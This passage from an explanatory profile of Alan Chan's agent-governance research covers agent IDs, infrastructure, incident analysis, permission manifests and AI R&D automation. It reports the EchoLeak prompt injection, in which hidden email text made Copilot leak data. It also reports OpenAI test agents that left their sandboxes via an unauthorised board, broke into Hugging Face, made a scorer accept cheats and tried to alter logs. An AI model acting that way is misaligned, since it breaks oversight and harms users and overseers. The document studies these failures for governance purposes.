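Suppose that the travel agent had delegated the hotel search to a sub-agent. The hotel's path to a responsible party would then look like this:

1. The sub-agent sends its ID with each of the forty booking requests, and the booking service records it.
2. The hotel reports the ID to the deployer, which can shut the sub-agent down.
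3. The ID links to the instance that created the sub-agent, which is the traveller's original session.
4. The deployer looks up which account opened that session. It gives the name to investigators, who may need a warrant.
5. The deployer's logs, if it kept any, show the hidden text from the travel-deals site.

The hotel can now establish who started the agent, who ran it and that an attacker interfered, but not who has to pay. That depends on liability law, and the attacker, the most obviously guilty party, never had an ID.

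Some of this may be possible without IDs. In a similar scenario about scam calls, Chan and colleagues conceded that police could probably trace the culprit through internet providers, and that IDs might only save time. IDs have a clearer advantage when one agent harms several businesses. The access token that a hotel gives a program normally identifies the user only to that hotel. With a shared ID, ten hotels could discover that they had all dealt with the same agent, and an agent blocked by one hotel could not start afresh at the next.

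IDs burden users and deployers while much of the benefit goes to others, so the group expected the pressure to adopt them to come from outside. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID before an agent makes a large payment. Services could limit how many requests agents without IDs may send, and large companies could refuse to deal with those agents. HTTPS spread in much the same way. Browsers began to warn users about sites that lacked it, though no central authority imposed it.

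The group recommended only limited experiments, in which services would still admit agents without IDs. They feared that people might rely on IDs too much. If a thief's agent used the traveller's ID, the traveller could face a false accusation and lack the expertise to contest it, so an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation. Companies could also follow an ID from site to site, as they do with cookies, and try to influence what the agent buys. If agents with IDs dealt mainly with one another, people who objected to being tracked might have no practical way to refuse an ID.

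### Infrastructure around the agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, treats IDs as one part of agent infrastructure. The paper defines this as technical systems and shared protocols outside an agent that shape how it interacts with the world. Such infrastructure is comparable to traffic lights and roundabouts, which improve the road rather than the driver. The paper groups the possible systems by three functions: attributing actions to someone, shaping interactions, and responding when something goes wrong.

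Identity binding supports attribution. Someone verifies a legal identity, such as a person's or a company's, and links it to the agent or its actions, much as a registry links a licence plate to a car's owner. The hotel does not need to see the traveller's name. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only in a dispute, or could confirm only that a real person is behind the agent. This would fill the gap in step 4, which relied entirely on the deployer's own account records. It would also create a new store of personal data that thieves and governments could target.

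Agent channels shape interactions by separating agents' traffic from other traffic. A booking service could offer one API for agents and another for other users, or agents could have their own block of internet addresses. If a malicious message began spreading between agents, the service could close their channel while people continued to book rooms. To encourage agents to use their channel, the service could make it faster or less restricted. Chan and colleagues thought that setting up these channels might be urgent. Agents in early 2025 still struggled with websites designed for people, so a simpler interface had an advantage that would shrink as agents improved.

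A rollback responds to an agent's action by voiding or reversing it. The traveller and the hotel might agree beforehand that a booking does not count if an independent monitor finds that someone had hijacked the agent. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments. But a hotel cannot plan if it cannot rely on its bookings, and users who know they can undo everything may stop supervising their agents. The group suggested an insurance premium or a deductible to give users some reason to stay careful. Unlike IDs, which are useless to a hotel that cannot read them, rollbacks are useful even if few others adopt them.

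The catalogue also includes certification, which has a discouraging precedent. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often carried out no checks. Chan and colleagues cite research by Benjamin Edelman, who found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. An "injection-free" badge on an AI travel agent could be similarly misleading if nobody checks the certifiers' work.

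### A backup that can be turned up or down

Chan worked on measures outside AI agents, while many other researchers worked on the agents themselves. In Filan's AXRP interview, *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*, he called measures on the agent itself useful and probably necessary, and did not claim that outside measures were more robust. He wanted both, as in the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, where each layer has holes and the next layer covers some of them. Measures on the agent might fail because competition leads companies to neglect alignment, or because training does not carry over to new situations.

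He put the case more simply in a talk, *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*. A chatbot affects the world through its user, but an agent that wants to scam someone has to contact that person and move money. If everyone refuses to deal with it, it achieves nothing. This argument is persuasive for agents that need other people's services, but the layers are less independent than in the cheese analogy. An agent capable enough to get around its training may also be capable enough to steal an ID or pass as a human. Chan called enforcement an important open question and suggested repurposing anti-bot techniques like those of the internet company Cloudflare, so that websites could block any agent without a valid ID.

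Because the pace of AI progress is uncertain, he said on AXRP, he also looked for infrastructure that society could scale up or down as evidence came in. If agents cause few problems, an ID need only reveal that an agent is present. If they keep finding ways around their restrictions, the ID could also name an accountable user and list the agent's tools, so that others can be wary of any with suspiciously many. He regarded IDs as a fairly easy win, partly because the EU's AI Act already requires that people know when they are dealing with AI, but he was not sure they would be useful.

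A government-mandated kill switch would fail Chan's test. Such a mandate might require OpenAI and Anthropic to let an outside authority shut down any agent by its ID. Chan thought the switch would be hard to remove later and that the government might misuse it, and he spoke of "a point of no return". In the hotel example, by contrast, the deployer shuts down its own agent after complaints.

IDs may also be hard to scale down. In the IDs paper, Chan and his co-authors warned that once IDs exist, there may be pressure to attach more information to them. In the infrastructure paper, they described how hard it is to replace a protocol that everyone uses. The internet's routing system lets any network claim to have a route to any other, and in 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally brought it down worldwide. A version with verifiable routes has still been slow to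 spread.

### What governments should provide

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, an undated GovAI post, Chan returned to the question of who should build agent infrastructure. He answered that it should mostly be private firms. People will pay for agents they can control, so developers have reason to offer spending limits, previews and undo functions. Platforms want to keep out spam while admitting paying customers, so they have reason to develop identification. Google had already released a protocol that lets agents communicate.

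Only one gap clearly required a government to fill it. If an agent is to present its user's official ID, the state has to give others a way to check that the ID is genuine. In the example, this would let the hotel confirm that a real, identifiable person had authorised the booking.

Firms have weaker reasons to protect against failures that affect everyone at once. An instruction planted on a supplier's website could hijack the agents of every business that uses the same AI company. Chan pointed to finance, where US regulators standardised trading halts only after the 1987 crash and created a council to watch for systemic risk only after the 2008 crisis. He recommended that governments monitor this risk in agents, along with whether private infrastructure is secure, treats all agents fairly and works with competing systems. He saw no case yet for significant intervention beyond that.

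This is less interventionist than some options in the IDs paper, such as government mandates for consequential services like banks. It fits his preference for measures that can be expanded as evidence accumulates, although in his own examples from finance that evidence was a crash.

### Criticism and uptake

Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, raises a difficulty for the whole approach in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), which applies the economics and law of agency to AI agents. These fields deal with people who act on behalf of others. An employer, for example, can offer incentives, watch what an employee does and enforce the contract. Kolt argues that these tools might not be effective for AI agents, which make decisions that nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. A log of the forty bookings would arrive too late to help the hotel, and a log of forty million might be more than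 any regulator could read. Kolt still calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support visibility, inclusivity and liability. He co-authored the visibility and IDs papers, so his agreement on the remedy is not independent support.

*How to Count AIs*, a legal article on the liability of AI agents, questions the unit that an ID is supposed to identify. AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, and what looks like one agent is often a group of instances running on several models. The article distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable goals. Chan's proposals do better on thin identity. Identity binding leads from the booking to the traveller, and links between instances help when the agent has delegated the work. An ID for a chat session does not provide thick identity, because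 the session may not last and its goals may not be stable. The IDs paper handles some cases of copying and merging by giving the new instance an ID with links to the old ones. It also acknowledges that a deployer cannot see a system that a user assembles privately, and that a user can avoid the links by pasting an old session's inputs into a new one.

Some of the apparent uptake of Chan's ideas is his own later work rather than adoption by others. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), which his website lists among his publications, addresses the problem of tokens that have no meaning outside a single service. It pairs a local identifier, valid in one domain, with a global identifier that other systems can trace back to the local one.

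Other projects developed in parallel. The IDs paper credits Yonadav Shavit and colleagues with an earlier discussion, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023). Google's protocol and Cloudflare's anti-bot methods respond to needs that Chan also identified, though blocking unwanted agents still falls short of asking them for an ID. He cites both as examples of what companies were already doing. They are good evidence that the needs are real, but not that either company took its design from him.

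Full adoption would mean that deployers issue IDs for individual instances and that services ask for them. Evidence of adoption might appear in the agent identity standards of 2025 and 2026, but whether Chan's papers influenced them remains an open question. A resemblance would prove little, since anyone designing such a standard is likely to borrow from website certificates and login systems, as Chan did. A citation would show that the drafters knew the papers. Better evidence would be a distinctive feature, such as the link from a sub-agent to the instance that created it, together with some record of where the drafters got it.

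## Research at GovAI since 2025 on incidents, web access, disclosure and public services

In November 2026, GovAI listed Chan's research focus as AI agents. His wider interests were technical AI governance and societal resilience (how well a society can absorb the effects of AI). He was recently promoted to Senior Research Fellow. The website of MATS, where he mentors trainee researchers, listed him as a Research Fellow in December 2025, and his own website still did after March 2026. Three of his recent co-authors did their work as seasonal fellows at GovAI.

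Chan's earlier papers discussed agent IDs and infrastructure that somebody would have to build, while much of his work since mid-2025 is about information that companies already have but mostly do not share.

### Why an agent went wrong

Public databases of AI incidents rely largely on news reports, so they can record what happened but seldom why. In aviation, investigators trace an accident back from the pilot's mistake to working conditions, supervision and the airline's organization. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), led by Carson Ezell, adapted this approach to AI.

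They distinguish three kinds of cause. System factors are in place before anyone uses the agent, such as its training data, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the particular task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors lead most directly to the harm. The agent overlooks or misunderstands something, decides badly, or carries out a sound decision wrongly. "Cognitive" describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

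The paper's main example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything. The email is the contextual factor, and the system factor is scaffolding that failed to catch either the instructions or the leak. The cognitive error is unknown. Copilot may have mistaken the attacker's text for its user's request, or it may have recognised the text as malicious and obeyed anyway, and each error needs a different fix. The model's written reasoning might show which error occurred, although it does not always match what produced the action.

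Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep:

- activity logs, including the model's reasoning and the inputs and outputs of each component
- documentation of the system and of every change to it, plus a way for investigators to rerun the model after a serious incident
- details of the tools, such as what the agent tried to do with them and what errors came back

Public reports could contain redacted records, and investigators could request the rest. But the records may have been deleted by then. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), incident analysis was still at an early stage.

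### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 showed how much of this information an outsider could get. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test, each in its own sandbox. They began communicating through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

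They made the most progress with the kind of evidence found in activity logs. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reported that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. The agents then spent days working together to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Nobody could have learned this from news reports. The findings also cover much of the context, including the sandboxes, the board and the scorer.

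METR's investigation was probably weakest on system factors. METR set out to understand how the agents behaved, and three people could hardly audit the agents' training as well in six days. Yet METR considered training important. Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the technology news site The Decoder reported that METR wanted investigations into the "motives" behind such behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. OpenAI also chose the period under study, 7 to 13 July, and could redact the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

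The case also reveals two weaknesses in Ezell and colleagues' framework. First, it relies heavily on logs, which these agents tried to alter, so investigators need records that agents cannot edit. Second, it traces causes through a single agent. When 1,200 agents share a message board, one agent's action becomes the next one's context, and closing the board may do more good than repairing any single agent.

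### Telling agents what they may do

Most agents visit websites for ordinary errands, but many site owners cannot tell them from harmful bots, so they block both. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan et al., 2026) proposes a file in which site owners state what agents may do. Samuele Marro of the University of Oxford led the paper, and Chan is the second of its 15 authors.

Their model is robots.txt, a text file that has told search engines' crawlers which pages to avoid since 1994. It cannot express a rule such as "read this page but do not press the button". The new file, agent-permissions.json, can. A hotel that wanted no more surprise bookings for forty rooms could publish this rule:

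```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#book-room",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": {
    "human_in_the_loop": true,
    "rate_limit": {"max_requests": 2, "window_seconds": 3600}
  }
}
```

An agent may click the booking button at most twice an hour, and only with a person's confirmation. The agent's browser software can check this rule before every click. The best feature of the design is that this check happens outside the language model, so the browser can still refuse the click if hidden text on another site has hijacked the model.

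Some rules, such as a ban on unsolicited messages, are too vague for a browser to check. Sites write these in ordinary language, and the agent receives them along with its other instructions. A malicious site could use this channel for an attack, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted.

Nothing forces an agent to comply with the file. The group expects sites to focus on blocking agents that break the rules, so compliant agents will face fewer blocks and CAPTCHAs. If the common software libraries for building agents check the file by default, ignoring it will also take deliberate effort. Major search engines have consistently respected robots.txt, but many data scrapers ignore it because they want the content it restricts. Whether agents comply may depend on the task. Someone booking one room loses little by complying, but a ticket tout who wants two hundred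 concert seats has a strong reason to turn the check off. The group concedes that sites funded by advertising may not want agents at all.

The team built a Python library that applies the rules and a tool that writes the file for a site owner. These show that the scheme is easy to implement, so the main uncertainty is whether it will be adopted.

### Evidence that models follow their specs

A model spec is a developer's published description of how its model is meant to behave. A parent can read in OpenAI's spec how the model should treat a child, but can't learn from it how often the model does so. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post he wrote alone in February 2026, Chan asks developers to publish evidence of adherence, covering both results and procedures.

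For results, a developer would report a test for every behaviour in the spec or explain why there is none. It would also keep measuring after release and maintain a public list of serious violations. For procedures, it would describe, for instance, who is responsible for adherence and whether employees can blow the whistle on egregious violations. Chan gives the example of a gap at Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 an unauthorised change to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, led it to make frequent antisemitic comments, but xAI's risk management framework from the following month described no measures against such changes.

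The results may be hard to interpret. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, had a model from each company judge its own answers against the company's guidelines. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. Averaging over judges from all three companies made little difference, but each company was tested on different promises, and one could raise its score by promising less. Chan acknowledges that pressure to show adherence could lead developers to make specs vaguer or leave out the difficult parts. He replies that they might still work on those parts internally and publish them after succeeding, though this would be voluntary.

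In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests for its own spec, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Jason Wolfe had commented on a draft of Chan's post, but the tests came out only five weeks after the post, so they are weak evidence of its influence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers some of the same topics. Its signatories commit to describing their models' principles, system prompts, priorities among instructions and topics for refusal (Chan, 2026, *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*).

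### Measuring how far AI does AI research

It is even harder for outsiders to see what AI does inside the companies that build it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and development. Of the paper's five authors, Chan, Ranay Padarath and Joe Kwon are equal first authors, and Markus Anderljung is the senior author.

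Developers usually publish benchmark scores, which show how well a model does on set tasks, mostly in programming. Real research has vaguer goals, takes longer and requires coordination between projects, so a high score does not show how much faster a company is working. It also does not show whether anyone checks the output. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Automation could widen this gap by producing more code than people can review, or narrow it, since AI systems leave fuller records than human researchers and free up time for checking.

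| Source of data | Metrics | Example | Weakness of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 5 | How often a company's oversight catches a model that researchers have told to sabotage its work | It does not show whether a model would attempt sabotage unprompted |
| Staff surveys | 2 | How much AI contributed to a decision to start a training run | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Daily operations | 3 | The share of AI-generated work with defects, by level of review | Reviewers may be better at catching human errors |
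| Company organization | 4 | Computing costs as a share of research spending | The share also rises when a company trains a bigger model |

The metrics work best in combination. Anthropic, for example, reported that the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This figure is more informative about automation than a benchmark score, but supervision may have become lighter either because the models were reliable or because people could not keep up. Defect rates at each level of review would help distinguish these explanations.

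Most of the metrics show automation only after it has happened, and they could miss the most important step. If AI did everything except choose the direction of research, the metrics would show extensive automation even though people still limited the pace. Automating that last task could then speed up progress enormously while barely changing the metrics. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation to avoid regulation, so Chan and colleagues want independent checks.

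### The argument about an intelligence explosion

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider how far such a speed-up could go. Chan is the first of 22 authors, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton's textbook co-author. They define an intelligence explosion as AI accelerating its own progress until years of advances take months or less. They focus on software because a company can start using a better model almost immediately, whereas new chips and factories take years.

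The argument rests on a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that makes AI software more efficient, the same chips can then run more and better automated researchers, and those researchers improve the software further. Ideas also get harder to find, so the outcome depends on r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

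Suppose AI does all the research, the supply of chips is fixed and r is 1.5. Doubling the total effort makes the software about 2.8 times as efficient, so the workforce is 2.8 times as large. The next doubling requires twice as much work but takes about 71% as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

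Limited computing power may well get in the way too, because researchers need it to test their ideas. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is not possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. Small experiments sometimes predict what will work at large scale, but they may become less informative as models grow. The tenfold figure is based on the assumption that computing power won't be a bottleneck, so it is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

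Their policy proposals depend less on the figure. They want governments to require reports on automation, develop ways to steer or constrain an explosion, and prepare society for one. The case for reporting is strongest because the companies hold much of the data that could settle the question about computing power. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in its report on an expert workshop that new evidence may not resolve disagreements, because people make different assumptions about how AI research works. That would also make it hard to agree on when to act. Chan once put the chance of AGI before 2035 at over 30%. He and his co-authors now say that full automation of AI research within a few years "should be taken seriously".

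### When asking the government becomes easy

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that strains a service. Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin led the work. Long forms and obscure rules keep down demand for many public services, because some people never claim what they are entitled to. Governments may budget for this, as the UK's Department for Work and Pensions does by basing its benefit budgets on past take-up. An AI system that explains the rules and drafts the claim makes claiming much easier.

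They used language models to search for cases in 13 types of service across 12 countries, and Schmitz reviewed the results. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 met their criteria, which were a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to make, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable source that attributed the change to AI. Some German social courts, for example, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. There is no evidence that the claimants win more often.

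Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the surges. Only 25 cases have figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out. The group argues that any other explanation would require many officials to have wrongly blamed AI independently of one another. But officials in different countries read the same news about AI, so their mistakes need not be independent. "Agentic" also overstates what the group found, since in almost every case AI wrote the text and a person did the rest by hand. There is fairly good evidence that AI-written text is adding to the workload of some offices, but surges caused by agents that file claims on their own are still a prediction.

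Governments can respond fastest by making requests harder again. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. Such measures have worked in earlier surges, but they most affect people who are poor or bad with computers, some of whom had the most to gain from AI's help. A fee that deters someone on benefits may not deter a firm that files thousands of claims. A flat fee also doesn't discourage long submissions, such as a 4,000-page letter.

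Agencies could instead handle more requests, for instance by simplifying forms or giving staff AI tools. Digital identity checks would let an agency limit requests per person without charging anyone, though people without a digital identity would need another way to access the service. Rebuilding a service can take years, so Schmitz and colleagues advise governments to identify their most exposed services now, add identity checks to them, and determine which other measures are legal. A government that waits until a backlog forms may only have time to introduce fees and similar barriers.
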